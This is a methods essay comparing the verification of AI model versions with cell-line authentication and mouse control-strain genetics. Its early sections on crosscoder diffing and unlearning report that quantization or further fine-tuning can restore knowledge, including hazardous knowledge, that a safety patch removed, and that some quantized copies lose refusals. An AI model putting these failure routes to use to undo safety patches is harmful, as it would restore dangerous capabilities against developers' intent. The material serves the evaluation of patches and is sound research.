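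Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained a crosscoder to predict the difference between the siblings' activations as well as the activations themselves. They tested it on ten fine-tuned models whose training was known, and in all ten it found a direction related to the change. An alternative that reserves concepts for both models to share succeeded in six. For one version of an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder, the paper lists five successes in one place but gives the total as four in another. Adding the directions to the original models often produced the fine-tuned behaviour. For example, a model that had rejected a false claim about baking began to endorse it.

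Six of the ten models were cases of emergent misalignment, so the ten-out-of-ten result covers a narrower range of cases than it suggests. The method was weakest on subliminal learning. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats, the direction it found had little consistent effect on answers to unrelated questions. When Kassem and colleagues added that direction to the original model, the model talked more about animals in general.

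They also ran the equivalent of a zero-size edit by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means that a concept is equally strong in both copies, every concept they checked fell between 0.492 and 0.506. The method therefore doesn't produce false differences between identical models. A harder test would compare the original with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, which would really differ, but in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. If a developer had accidentally left a dataset out of one version's training, a crosscoder might well detect the effect, but it couldn't show that the omission was accidental.

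These tools can all miss some differences between model versions. The experiments by Minder and by Kassem covered small models and usually one middle layer, so they could miss a change elsewhere. A crosscoder also learns only from the texts that researchers give it, and those texts may contain no sign of a behaviour with a rare trigger.

### A patch can fail at another precision

Unlearning is a patch meant to remove particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text or instructions for weapons, while leaving the rest of the model intact. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantizing a patched model can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), patched models kept on average about 13% of the original's knowledge before 4-bit quantization and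 about 54% after it, as measured on MUSE-NEWS, an unlearning benchmark.

*QUAIL* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Quantization divides the range of possible weight values into 2ᴺ steps, where N is the number of bits, and rounds each weight to the nearest step. Unlearning usually changes weights only slightly to avoid harming other abilities, so a changed weight often rounds to the same value as before.

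Suppose the weights span a range of 1 and the patch moves each by 0.001. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere within a step, the chance that its rounded value changes is the size of the move divided by the size of the step:

| Precision | Step size | Share of weights whose rounded value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1/256, or about 0.0039 | 26% |
| 4 bits | 1/16, or 0.0625 | 1.6% |

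At 4 bits, more than 98% of the weights round to the same values as in the unpatched model. The rest move by a whole rounding step, over 60 times as far as the patch moved them. Rounding therefore replaces the patch's many small, coordinated changes with a few large, scattered ones.

*Catastrophic Failure* proposed a larger learning rate for selected parts of the model, so that the changes are big enough to survive rounding. Later methods have had some success. *KUDA* (2026) unlearns at 16 bits and then tests the patched models at 8 and 4 bits without further training. On MUSE, the quantized models' results stayed close to the 16-bit ones. They fluctuated somewhat at 4 bits, but the knowledge did not consistently return. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the quantized models scored about the same as the 16-bit ones. General usefulness fell somewhat at 4 bits. Whether quantization brings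 the knowledge back therefore depends on the patch.

Because of that loss of usefulness, any baseline for a quantized copy, including the unpatched model here, needs the same quantization. Suppose 4-bit quantization alone leaves the original with 95% of its knowledge. Based on the MUSE-NEWS averages, the patch would then remove 87 percentage points at full precision (100 − 13) but only 41 at 4 bits (95 − 54).

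A successful test therefore supports a patch only in the configurations that the developer tested. A result at 16 bits doesn't cover the 4-bit copies that many people download. Nor does a result for one 4-bit format cover another, since AWQ and GPTQ copies lost far more refusals than most GGUF copies did in Kadadekar's study. Further fine-tuning counts as another configuration, and it often brings back suppressed knowledge. Developers who publish the weights can't control which configurations people will use, so they should list the formats, templates and attacks they tested the patch with and claim nothing about the rest.

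## How cell biologists check the identity of a cell line

Researchers who compare model versions can be wrong about which weights they have. Cell biologists have had the same problem with cell lines since the 1960s, and their records show how well several remedies worked.

A *cell line* is a population of cells that descends from one tissue sample and keeps dividing in the laboratory. Researchers grow the cells in dishes, move some to a fresh dish when space runs out (a passage), freeze spare vials and send samples to colleagues. Each line has a name, such as MCF-7, and a claimed origin, such as a breast tumour. Most people who use a line got it from someone else and trust its label, much as they would trust the label on a downloaded model.

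The label may be wrong because someone mixed up two vials, or because a few cells of another line got into the dish. If the contaminating cells divide faster, they eventually outnumber the original ones. Suppose that one cell in a million is a contaminant, and that the contaminants double every day while the original cells double every two days. The ratio of contaminants to original cells then doubles every two days. After 40 days the contaminants make up half of the culture, and after 60 days they make up 99.9% of it, while the label still names the original line.

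### Decades of ignored warnings

Researchers in Baltimore started HeLa, the first human cell line that could grow indefinitely, in 1951 from the cervical cancer of a patient named Henrietta Lacks. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026) reports that laboratories passed cell stocks around informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper. In 1967 Stanley Gartler reported that HeLa cells had replaced the original cells in 18 supposedly different lines. Walter Nelson-Rees later found HeLa in more than 40 cultures, and both men met disbelief and resentment.

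Fifty years after Gartler's report, Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how much of the literature relied on false lines. They searched for papers that named any of 451 lines with no known authentic stock, or that cited the paper introducing one of those lines. They found 32,755 articles, 57% of them from 2000 or later. Other papers had cited these articles more than 500,000 times.

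Up to a tenth of the articles may be false hits, but the search also missed papers that name their cell lines only in the methods section, so the true number is probably higher. The number of wrong conclusions is harder to estimate, because some experiments work equally well with any human cells. Souren, Fusenig and colleagues (2022), in *Cell line authentication*, cite an estimate that researchers spent about $990 million on 9,894 papers that used just two of the lines HeLa had replaced.

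Horbach and Halffman also followed individual lines, including ALVA-31, a prostate cancer line that researchers found in 2001 to be identical to another, PC-3. Of the 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31, 20 used it, and only two mentioned the problem. One team repeated its experiment on other prostate cancer lines, including PC-3, to check whether the result held beyond ALVA-31. The agreement between ALVA-31 and PC-3 added no independent support, because the team had tested the same line twice. A researcher would make the same mistake by treating Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share their weights, as two separate models.

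### The breast cancer line that was melanoma

In January 1976, researchers at the MD Anderson Hospital began growing cells from a 31-year-old woman with breast cancer. The resulting line, MDA-MB-435, grew quickly and spread readily in mice, so many laboratories used it to study how breast cancer spreads. But in 2000, a study of gene activity found that the cells looked like melanoma, a skin cancer. DNA tests then showed that they came from the same person as M14, a line from a man with melanoma.

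The DNA match didn't show which of the two labels was wrong. MDA-MB-435 could produce proteins typical of breast cells. A 2009 letter also pointed out that MDA-MB-435 cells had two X chromosomes, as a woman's normally do, and suggested that M14 might be the mislabeled line.

*Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA-MB-435* (Korch, Hall and colleagues, 2017) used old samples to show that M14 was authentic and that MDA-MB-435 descended from it. A repository still had blood serum from the melanoma patient, dated 1973, and vials of M14 that its staff had frozen on 2 December 1975, seven weeks before anyone grew MDA-MB-435. Both cell lines matched the serum. The second X chromosome had wrongly suggested a female donor, since M14 had lost most of its Y chromosome and probably duplicated its X.

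The mix-up probably happened before 1982. The scientist who started MDA-MB-435 noted that the cells resembled the original tumour until a faster-growing, spindle-shaped cell appeared. Korch and colleagues think this was M14 taking over the culture, although the scientist's laboratory distributed it as a variant of the breast cancer line. Years after DNA tests exposed the problem, researchers still described MDA-MB-435 as a breast cancer line in 123 of 221 papers (56%) published between 2013 and 2016.

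The DNA match couldn't show which cell line came first, just as an ancestry test on model weights can't show which model came first. The dates on the vials established the order of the cell lines, and dated copies of early checkpoints could do the same for models.

### How STR profiling works

The standard identity test for human cells, which Korch and colleagues used, is short tandem repeat (STR) profiling. Masters, Thomson and colleagues proposed it in 2001, after testing 253 lines, in *Short tandem repeat profiling provides an international reference standard*. A short tandem repeat is a place in the DNA where a sequence of a few letters occurs several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone inherits one version, or allele, from each parent, and the two may be the same length. At one such place, called TH01, the M14 donor had alleles with 6 and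 7 repeats, while HeLa has only 7.

Many people share the same alleles at one marker, but very few share them at a dozen. The cell bank ATCC, in *STR Profiling Analysis*, uses 13 core markers and puts their power to tell unrelated people apart at about 1 in 50 quadrillion. The test has five steps:

1. Extract DNA from a sample of the culture.
2. Make many copies of the marker regions, along with a gene that differs between the X and Y chromosomes.
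3. Separate the copies by length, by drawing them through a thin tube with an electric field.
4. Read each peak in the output as one allele and write down its number of repeats.
5. Compare the list with a reference profile of the line the sample is supposed to be.

The usual measure of agreement is the Tanabe score, for which Meurer, Brenner and Weiskirchen (2022), in *Multiplex short tandem repeat profiling of immortalized hepatic stellate cell line*, give the formula:

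score = 2 × shared alleles / (alleles in the sample + alleles in the reference)

If a sample has 15 alleles, the reference has 16 and they share 14, the score is 28/31, or 90%. The profiles that Korch and colleagues published give these scores against the melanoma patient's serum, which had 30 alleles:

| Sample | Alleles | Shared with the serum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML14, a line from the same patient's white blood cells | 31 | 29 | 95% |
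| M14, frozen in 1975 | 26 | 26 | 93% |
| MDA-MB-435S, an offshoot of MDA-MB-435 | 24 | 23 | 85% |

All three came from one man, but none reaches 100% because cells lose and gain alleles as they divide in culture. Laboratories therefore need a threshold, and their thresholds differ. ATCC's *Understanding the matching algorithm* treats a score of 90% or more as very probably a match and requires further analysis between 80% and 90%. The British testing service NorthGene accepts a score above 80% as related and calls one between 59% and 80% inconclusive. The 85% for MDA-MB-435S would count as related at NorthGene but need further analysis under ATCC's rule.

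Two different cell lines can still score above the threshold. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines*, found that a bile duct cancer line and a lung cancer line matched at 88.9% on nine markers. The match fell to 48.2% on 21 markers, and a separate DNA test confirmed that the lines were different.

Mixtures of cell lines can also produce false matches. Ralston and Haskayne (2026), in *Cell line authentication*, describe a sample of the line CHP-212 that NorthGene tested at 16 markers. The sample had all 27 alleles in the reference profile and 11 more, so it scored 54/65, or 83%, which is a pass. But it had four alleles at one marker, where a person normally has at most two. The testers then used the Masters score, which divides the number of shared alleles by the number in the reference alone. The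 sample scored 100% against both CHP-212 and a lung cancer line, NCI-H1299, so it very probably contained both.

The test can miss a small contamination. When Huang and colleagues mixed HeLa into another line, HeLa's alleches appeared at 5% of the sample but not at 1%. At the growth rates in the invented example above, contaminating cells would go from 1% of a culture to half of it in about two weeks. Standard STR tests for human cells also aren't designed to detect cells from other species.

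### How well the checks work

Since 2010 biologists have also kept a public list of known false lines, now run by the International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC). *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register* (Weiskirchen, 2026) reports that the February 2026 version has 608 entries. For 560 of them no authentic stock is known, and 145 are really HeLa. The register lists these 560 lines and those that researchers can still get in authentic form on separate sheets, and gives sources for the authentic stock. A third sheet lists lines that the committee has cleared after re-examining the evidence.

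The ICLAC register can include only the mix-ups that someone has found and reported, and new ones keep happening. NorthGene tested 1,328 samples of established human lines in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 4.7% were misidentified and a further 1.8% were contaminated. In 2025, the figures were 2.4% and 1.6%. None of these lines was on the register, so Ralston and Haskayne think the errors probably happened in the laboratories that grew the cells.

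The fall from 4.7% to 2.4% is weak evidence of progress, because the mix of customers may have changed. The rates also may not apply to laboratories that don't pay for tests, because the customers may be more careful than most or may send in samples they already suspect.

A journal's records show how the register and the DNA test complement each other. Between July 2018 and June 2021, the *International Journal of Cancer* checked 4,138 human cell lines in 747 manuscripts. Souren and colleagues, some of whom work for the journal, report that 216 of the lines (5.2%) were misidentified. Of these, 126 now appear in a free database as false lines with no authentic stock, so a quick search can find them. Identifying many of the others would have required a DNA test.

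Where a laboratory gets its cells also matters. Souren and colleagues cite the records of a German cell bank, which received 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines between 1990 and 2014. The share of contaminated lines fell from 15% to 6% among those that came from their originators or from certified banks, but stayed between 14% and 18% among those from other laboratories.

### Rules work when someone enforces them

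Cell biologists have had a testing standard since 2012. According to Drug Discovery News' *Working together to eradicate cell line misidentification and contamination*, the standard recommends a short tandem repeat (STR) test when a laboratory first grows a line, when it freezes its first stock, after two or three passages during the experiments, and at publication. The US National Institutes of Health, a major funder, considers how applicants will authenticate their cells when it reviews grants. Many journals also have authentication policies, though some only recommend testing.

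Compliance is patchy. Menke, Roelandse and colleagues (2020), in *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, used software to scan the methods sections of more than a million papers. For each journal, they calculated the share of 2019 papers using cell lines that reported a check for identity or contamination. Even in the 15 journals with the highest shares, the figure ranged from 71% at *eLife* to 34% at *Nature Communications*. These figures overstate identity testing because they include papers that tested only for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant. The software was also relatively poor at recognising reports of identity or contamination checks.

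Across all the journals, Menke and colleagues could identify only 39% of the cell lines in 2019 papers, barely more than the 37% in 1997. Evertz and colleagues found a similar problem with vague model names in security research, and it may not improve by itself either. Menke and colleagues note that general instructions to authors had little effect on the use of standard identifiers for research materials, but direct requests from editors worked very well.

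The *International Journal of Cancer* goes further and asks for authentication documents no more than three years old before it sends a manuscript to reviewers. About 65% of submissions arrived without valid documents. The journal rejected 35 manuscripts (4.7%) over severe cell line problems, including six with clearly falsified paperwork. But most of the manuscripts it rejects for such problems later appear in other journals. Its editors had tried to persuade leading journals and funders to adopt a shared rule, but those they approached said that authors and reviewers were responsible.

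### The right cells can still behave differently

STR profiling shows that a culture came from the right person, but not that its cells still behave like their ancestors or like another laboratory's copy of the line.

In *Genetic and transcriptional evolution alters cancer cell line drug response*, Ben-David, Siranosian and colleagues (2018) tested 321 drugs on each of 27 versions of the breast cancer line MCF-7. Of the 55 drugs that cut the growth of at least one version by more than half, 48 (87%) had almost no effect on at least one other. The cells took between 22 and 78 hours to double in number, depending on the version. PTEN, a gene that helps to prevent tumours, was missing from 17 of the 27 versions.

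With 27 versions, one odd culture could account for many of these failures. Ben-David and colleagues therefore also looked at the 42 drugs that worked strongly in at least two versions, and found that 33 of them (79%) were inactive in at least two others. Measurement error doesn't explain the failures well either, because repeated tests agreed closely and drugs that work in the same way failed on the same versions.

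To find out how the versions had come to differ, Ben-David and colleagues labelled the cells of one culture with DNA barcodes and grew them in five conditions, five times each. Cultures grown in the same conditions ended up with similar mixtures of barcodes. So the conditions in each laboratory favour some of the cells already in the dish, and two laboratories can end up with different populations without either making a mistake. Starting a new culture from a single cell doesn't prevent this variation, because the cell's descendants soon acquire new mutations.

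Cells from the same stock may differ between laboratories even when both handle them carefully. In *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* (2016), two laboratories received MCF-7 cells from the same ATCC lot and followed the same protocols. The cells matched the reference at all nine STR markers, yet they differed in how strongly the hormone estradiol made them grow. One laboratory then sent its cells to the other so that one person could examine both sets, and the two sets still differed in appearance and gene activity.

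HeLa has drifted too. In a 2019 comparison, researchers grew 14 HeLa samples from 13 laboratories under the same conditions. The samples differed in how many copies of each gene they had, which proteins they made and how they responded to infection with *Salmonella*. In one stock, the activity of 731 genes (6.4% of those measured) changed more than twofold over about three months of growth. Frattini, Fabbri and colleagues found in *High variability of genomic instability and gene expression profiling* (2015) that low oxygen activated different pathways in four batches of HeLa, so the same experiment could lead to different conclusions depending on the batch.

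Some cell lines are more stable than others. *Genomic and phenotypic stability of fusion-driven pediatric sarcoma cell lines* (2025) reports that gene activity varied two to three times less among versions of a childhood bone cancer line than among versions of HeLa or MCF-7.

An untreated culture from another laboratory is a poor control, even if its STR profile matches perfectly. It is safer to divide one culture, treat half and grow both halves side by side. Mouse geneticists take similar care to match the genetic background of their control animals.

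### What carries over to models

A public register of mix-ups would be useful for models. The entry for pythia-14m, for example, could list the commits that reportedly held the wrong weights, when they were online and where to find the right ones. Readers of older papers could then check whether a result was affected. But researchers kept using ALVA-31 for 15 years after the mix-up was exposed, so a list that people must remember to check won't be enough. The software that loads a model could look up the model's hash in the register and display a warning if it is listed. Biologists have no equivalent, because checking a dish of cells requires a laboratory test.

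Researchers can also test models on receipt and again before publication, as with cell lines, and this takes far less work because computing a file's hash requires no laboratory. Checking the hash on receipt catches a wrong or damaged download. Checking it again before publication catches a change during the project, such as a colleague replacing the file or a script fetching a newer version. Conferences could ask for the hashes at submission and check them against the developer's list, since experience with cell lines suggests that many authors won't provide them unless asked.

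Both checks depend on a published reference profile. NorthGene couldn't authenticate 5.5% of the samples it received for authentication in 2024, and 7% in 2025, because they had no public STR profile. The gap is much wider for models, because outsiders have no file to hash when a company offers a model only through its own service.

A reference hash, where one exists, is a stricter test than an STR profile. STR profiling reads one or two dozen places in the DNA and has to tolerate some change. A hash covers every bit of the file, and stored weights don't drift, so it needs no 80% threshold. But a hash doesn't measure how close two files are. A harmless change of file format, a light fine-tune and a completely different model all produce a mismatch.

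A matching hash also doesn't show how the model behaves in use, because that depends on the running conditions too, just as cells with a perfect STR profile can respond differently to a drug. Cells that have drifted can't return to their earlier state, but a model's weights don't change, so anyone who restores the original conditions can repeat the test. A developer could therefore publish a second reference profile alongside the hash, consisting of a fixed set of harmless and harmful prompts, the exact conditions in which it ran them, and the range of answers it got. Before testing any intervention, a laboratory could run the same prompts on its own setup to check whether its baseline behaves like the developer's.

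## How mouse geneticists choose a control animal

Mouse geneticists often disable one gene in a mouse and compare the animal with a normal one, much as a safety researcher compares an edited model with the original. The comparison measures the effect of that gene only if the two mice share the rest of their DNA. In several published studies they did not, and in one of them the wrong control reversed the result.

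### Strains and substrains

Geneticists make mice alike by inbreeding. To found an *inbred strain*, a breeder mates brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations. A mouse has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and these matings gradually remove the differences between the copies and between the animals. Yoshiki, Ballard and Perez (2022), in *Genetic quality*, write that after 20 generations at least 98.7% of the copies match on average. Benavides, Rülicke and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic quality assurance and genetic monitoring of laboratory mice and rats*, cite an estimate that almost complete identity takes 36 generations.

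A *knockout* is a mouse in which researchers have disabled a chosen gene. A *wild-type* mouse has the normal version.

Inbred mice still acquire new mutations, so two colonies of one strain that are bred separately gradually become different *substrains*. The most widely used laboratory mouse, C57BL/6, has more than 20 substrains, according to *Metabolic differences and differentially expressed genes between C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N mice substrains*. Breeders have kept the two most common, C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N, apart since 1951. Yoshiki and colleagues cite a comparison of the two that found 34 single-letter DNA differences and two small insertions or deletions in the parts of genes that code for proteins. N mice have a mutation in the gene Crb1 that leads to blindness, and J mice lack part of Nnt, a gene for a mitochondrial enzyme.

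Those are few differences for a whole genome, and many researchers have treated J and N mice as interchangeable.

### The JNK2 result that reversed

An overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) damages the liver. Researchers wanted to know whether JNK2, a gene for a signalling enzyme, reduces or worsens that damage. A laboratory at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the drug to JNK2 knockouts and to ordinary J mice. The knockouts suffered more injury, which suggested that the gene protects the liver. Other researchers had compared knockouts with wild-type littermates and found the opposite.

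Bourdi, Davies and Pohl explained the conflict in 2011. According to their project summary on the grants database Grantome, the knockouts came from the Jackson Laboratory, which supplies J mice, but had been bred onto a different substrain, one with an intact Nnt gene. Mice of that substrain are more prone to this injury with or without JNK2. The NIH laboratory then compared the knockouts with N mice, measuring liver damage by ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells die. The knockouts had less damage, which meant that JNK2 contributes to the injury.

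Invented ALT values show how the sign can flip:

| Mice | ALT after the overdose (units per litre) |
|---|---|
| Wild-type J | 3,000 |
| Wild-type N | 8,000 |
| JNK2 knockout on the N background | 5,000 |

Against the J control, the knockout appears to raise ALT by 2,000. That figure is the sum of two effects:

5,000 − 3,000 = (5,000 − 8,000) + (8,000 − 3,000) = −3,000 + 5,000

Losing the gene lowers ALT by 3,000, and the N background raises it by 5,000. Similarly, comparing a fine-tuned model with its matched control separates the effect of fine-tuning on refusal rates from the effect of other differences between model versions.

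Later work supports the difference between the substrains. In *Differential susceptibility to acetaminophen-induced liver injury in sub-strains of C57BL/6 mice*, Duan, Davis and colleagues (2016) gave both substrains 200 mg/kg of acetaminophen, and the N mice had significantly more liver injury. A 2025 review, *The multiple mechanisms and modes of cell death after acetaminophen overdose*, also describes the substrains' susceptibility as markedly different.

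The cause is less clear. Bourdi and colleagues used Nnt to tell the substrains apart, but that doesn't show that the gene is responsible. Its enzyme helps mitochondria maintain their defences against this kind of chemical damage, so one would expect J mice, which lack the enzyme, to be more vulnerable. Bourdi and colleagues also found many other differences in gene activity between the livers of J mice and those of another supplier's C57BL/6 mice. A researcher can choose the right control without knowing which of these differences matters.

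The corrected comparison also left questions about the JNK enzymes open. *Mitochondrial–Lysosomal Axis in Acetaminophen Hepatotoxicity* describes a later experiment with mice whose liver cells lacked both JNK1 and JNK2, which again cast doubt on whether these enzymes drive the injury. Researchers made those mice by crossing a line on the J background with JNK2-deficient mice, so anyone interpreting the result has to consider the substrain again.

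Such mismatches are easy to make. Bourdi and colleagues tested 80 genetically engineered C57BL/6 mice from the Jackson Laboratory and found the intact Nnt gene in 27 of them (34%). Ordinary J mice would have been poor controls for those 27. Large international projects have also produced more than 5,000 knockout lines from N stem cells, but many laboratories keep J mice, and papers often omit the substrain.

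The risk can be hard for a reader to judge from a published design. For example, *Deficiency of Interleukin-15 Enhances Susceptibility to Acetaminophen-Induced Liver Injury in Mice* (Hou, Liao and colleagues, 2012) used knockouts that began on an N background and were crossed with J mice for four generations, with J mice as controls. After 400 milligrams of acetaminophen per kilogram, all eight knockouts died within five days, compared with six of ten controls. Each N variant far from the disabled gene had a 1 in 16 chance of surviving the four crosses, and variants close to the gene had a much higher chance. Any that survived could have made the knockouts more likely to die. The paper's conclusion may still be right, since most of the N variants should have been gone by then, but wild-type littermates would have been a safer control.

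### Why backcrossing keeps a gene's neighbours

For decades, geneticists used a knockout method that made a larger mismatch almost unavoidable. They disabled the gene in stem cells from a strain called 129, because the first suitable stem cells came from it, and grew mice that carried the change. They then *backcrossed* the mice by repeatedly mating them with C57BL/6 mice and keeping only the offspring that had inherited the disabled gene. Each cross halves the remaining 129 DNA on average, so after ten crosses, in theory, 99.9% of the genome comes from C57BL/6.

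That average is misleading for the DNA around the disabled gene. A parent passes on its chromosomes in long stretches, because the two members of a pair swap pieces at only a few points when eggs or sperm form. A neighbouring 129 gene stays with the disabled one unless a swap happens to fall between them. Geneticists measure the distance between two genes in centimorgans (cM), and for close neighbours 1 cM means about a 1% chance of separation per generation. If r is that chance, the neighbour is still there after n backcrosses with probability

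(1 − r)ⁿ

| Position of the neighbouring gene | Chance of separation per generation | Chance it remains after ten backcrosses |
|---|---|---|
| On another chromosome | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 cM away | About 10% | 35% |
| 1 cM away | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 cM away | 0.1% | 99% |

Ten more backcrosses would lower the 90% only to 82%, and reaching 50% would take 69 in all. Breeders can speed this up by testing the DNA on either side of the gene and breeding from the rare offspring in which a swap occurred nearby, but such offspring may never turn up for the gene's closest neighbours.

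A variant that travels with the disabled gene in this way is a *passenger mutation*. *The Use of CRISPR/Cas9 Gene Editing to Confirm Congenic Contaminations* (Ferrand, Croft and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate by Vanden Berghe and colleagues of how common these are. The 129 and C57BL/6 genomes differ at 1,395 places in 1,084 genes, and 188 of the differences create or remove a signal that ends a protein. No single knockout carries all of them, but an estimated 99.5% of the roughly 8,000 lines made from 129 stem cells have passenger mutations within 10 cM of the disabled gene, typically about 20.

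The best-known case concerns septic shock, the often fatal collapse that a severe infection can cause. Mice without the caspase-1 gene survived doses of a bacterial toxin that killed ordinary mice, and researchers attributed their survival to the loss of that gene. In 2011 Kayagaki and colleagues showed that the 129 strain has a broken copy of a neighbouring gene, caspase-11. The knockouts had inherited the broken copy, so neither gene worked in them, and their resistance depended on the loss of caspase-11.

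Holland, Rutkowski and Levin (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pro-inflammatory caspases in primates and rodents*, describe features of the two genes that fit this account. Caspase-11 binds the toxin directly inside the cell and triggers an inflammatory form of cell death. It also lies in the same 350,000-letter stretch of DNA as caspase-1. In mice, genes two million letters apart have roughly a 1% chance of being separated in each generation, so even genes at opposite ends of that stretch would stay together through ten backcrosses about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues found that half of the common laboratory strains have variants that may affect caspase-11 or the neighbouring caspase-12, so avoiding the 129 strain does not remove the problem.

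### Make the mutation again by another method

Ferrand and colleagues found an unwanted 129 gene in their own knockout mice. They were studying Tlr7, a gene for an immune sensor, using knockouts made from 129 stem cells and backcrossed ten times. They infected both knockout and ordinary mice with *Salmonella*. By day seven, all the ordinary mice were so ill that the researchers had to put them down, while only one knockout had reached that point by day 13. Bacterial counts in the spleen were more than 10,000 times higher in the ordinary mice. Losing Tlr7 appeared to give strong protection.

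Ferrand and colleagues then discovered that the knockouts had a working copy of Nramp1, a gene that helps cells control the bacteria and is defective in C57BL/6 mice. To separate the effects of the two genes, they used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable Tlr7 in immune cells that had the defective Nramp1. Losing Tlr7 now made no difference to the infection. This is strong evidence that Tlr7 doesn't affect infection in those immune cells, though it could still have an effect elsewhere in a living mouse.

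Nramp1 and Tlr7 are on different chromosomes, so backcrossing could have separated them. A particular unlinked gene would survive ten backcrosses by chance in only about one line in 1,000, so an accidental mating with another strain is also possible.

In a study of the gene Card19, a fault in the edit itself probably produced a misleading result. In *Genetic targeting of Card19 is linked to disrupted NINJ1 expression*, Bjanes, Garcia Sillas and colleagues (2021) examined a line of Card19 knockout mice from the company Lexicon Genetics. The mice's immune cells resisted bursting after infection, although the earlier steps that lead to bursting worked normally. The mice were also more likely to die of a *Yersinia* infection. These results made it look as if cells need Card19 to burst.

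Bjanes and colleagues made two new Card19 knockout lines with CRISPR, and the cells of both burst normally. They also put Card19 back into cells from the original line, which still resisted bursting. These cells resisted because a neighbouring gene, Ninj1, was much less active in them than in ordinary mice, and restoring Ninj1 made them burst. Disabling Card19 in the original line had apparently disrupted Ninj1 as well.

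The new lines might have behaved differently because of some fault of their own, and a failed attempt to restore Card19 might only mean that the added gene didn't work properly. Success with Ninj1 makes both explanations unlikely.

### What each remedy controls for

| Remedy | What it controls for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Littermate controls | Most background differences, and differences in mother, cage and food | Passenger mutations close to the disabled gene |
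| Exact substrain names | Mismatches that a reader could spot on paper | Wrong labels |
| Genotyping (testing the DNA) | Wrong labels and missing mutations | Differences at positions nobody tested |
| Renewing the colony from frozen embryos | New mutations that build up as the colony breeds | Differences that were present when the embryos were frozen |
| Independently made lines | Faults peculiar to one line | Faults that every line shares |
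| Restoring the gene | Effects that came from something other than the missing gene | Effects on early development that restoring the gene later can't undo |

To produce littermate controls, a breeder mates two mice that each have one working and one disabled copy of the gene. On average, a quarter of the pups are knockouts and a quarter are wild type, so getting ten of each takes about 40 pups. Littermates on a mixed background still differ from one another, but those differences are spread randomly across both groups and average out. Passenger mutations don't, because every knockout pup has the 129 version of the neighbouring DNA and nearly every wild-type pup has the C57BL/6 version. Comparing littermates therefore led to the right conclusion for JNK2 but would have led to the wrong one for caspase-1.

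To save money and space, laboratories often breed knockouts only with one another, which leaves no wild-type littermates. Ferrand and colleagues did this and kept ordinary mice from a separate colony in the same room. The two groups therefore shared the same surroundings but were not genetically matched.

A full strain name also identifies the branch of the strain. In "C57BL/6NTac", for example, N is the substrain and Tac is the supplier, Taconic Biosciences. Benavides and colleagues recommend giving every new user of an engineered line a "rodent passport" with the line's correct name, a full description of the mutation, the genetic background, a DNA test for checking the line, and any changes observed in the animals.

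Records still need checking. Yoshiki and colleagues report tests on more than 200 strains that researchers sent to a Japanese repository in 2019. Of these, 21% had incorrect information about their genetic modification, and 6% were contaminated with another strain's genes. Similar tests on about 400 lines in American repositories found unintended mutations or genetic markers in 15%. The makers of these lines thought them good enough to share, so the rates in private colonies could well be higher.

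Taconic Biosciences' *Understanding C57BL/6 Mouse Substrains in Preclinical Research* recommends frozen stocks and DNA tests to limit genetic drift in a colony. The company sells mice and has an interest in the advice, but the reasoning is sound. Frozen embryos acquire no new mutations from breeding, so a breeder who restarts the colony from them every few generations discards the mutations that have built up since the embryos were frozen.

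Matching the background may also limit how far a result applies. The *ob* mutation makes mice obese and diabetic, but Yoshiki and colleagues note that the diabetes is temporary in C57BL/6 mice and severe and lifelong in a related strain, C57BLKS/J. Experiments with perfectly matched controls can produce either result, because the mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome. The effect of a fine-tune can likewise depend on the model it starts from.

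### Which remedies suit models

The nearest equivalent of littermates is a set of models fine-tuned from one parent checkpoint whose hash the researcher has verified. These models are better matched than littermates because they start from identical weights. Testing them on the same serving stack in the same week is like housing littermates in the same cage. A copy fine-tuned on harmless data serves as the control, like a wild-type littermate raised alongside a knockout mouse.

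Researchers can make the JNK2 mistake just as easily with downloaded models. Suppose someone fine-tunes the base version of a model on a coding dataset and publishes the result under the family's name. Another researcher compares it with the developer's instruction-tuned version and finds that the coding model refuses far fewer harmful requests. Most of that gap may have existed before the fine-tuning, just as the N mice had vulnerable livers before anyone removed JNK2. To find out, the researcher has to test the base version too.

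The strain name "C57BL/6" is about as precise as the model name "Llama 3.1 8B". A model's counterpart to a substrain name is its repository, commit and file hash, plus the same details for its parent model. A model's passport would add the hash of the training data, the fine-tuning settings, the chat template and a short test that new users can run to confirm the expected behaviour. Like a rodent passport, it should stay with every copy. People who convert or quantize a model for others often publish it under a new account, and its history is easily lost when they do.

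Genotyping works better for models than for mice, because a geneticist usually tests selected positions in the genome, while a researcher with two weight files can compare every weight. If a developer describes a patch as a change to one layer, this comparison shows whether any other layer changed too. A company that hosts models could run it automatically on every upload that lists a parent model, much as the repositories test incoming mice. The comparison shows which weights changed, but not how those changes affect the model's behavior.

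Model developers mostly don't need to renew their stock, because stored weights don't mutate. Drift occurs when people retrain a model, convert its files or change the serving stack. Researchers can usefully borrow the habit of starting each experiment from the archived parent rather than from whichever copy a colleague used last. It also helps to archive the inference engine and its settings. Retraining can't replace the archive. Benavides and colleagues point out that breeders who remade an inbred strain from the same founders would get a genetically distinct strain, because chance decides which variants survive. Chang and colleagues found something similar when they repeated a pretraining run with its original seed.

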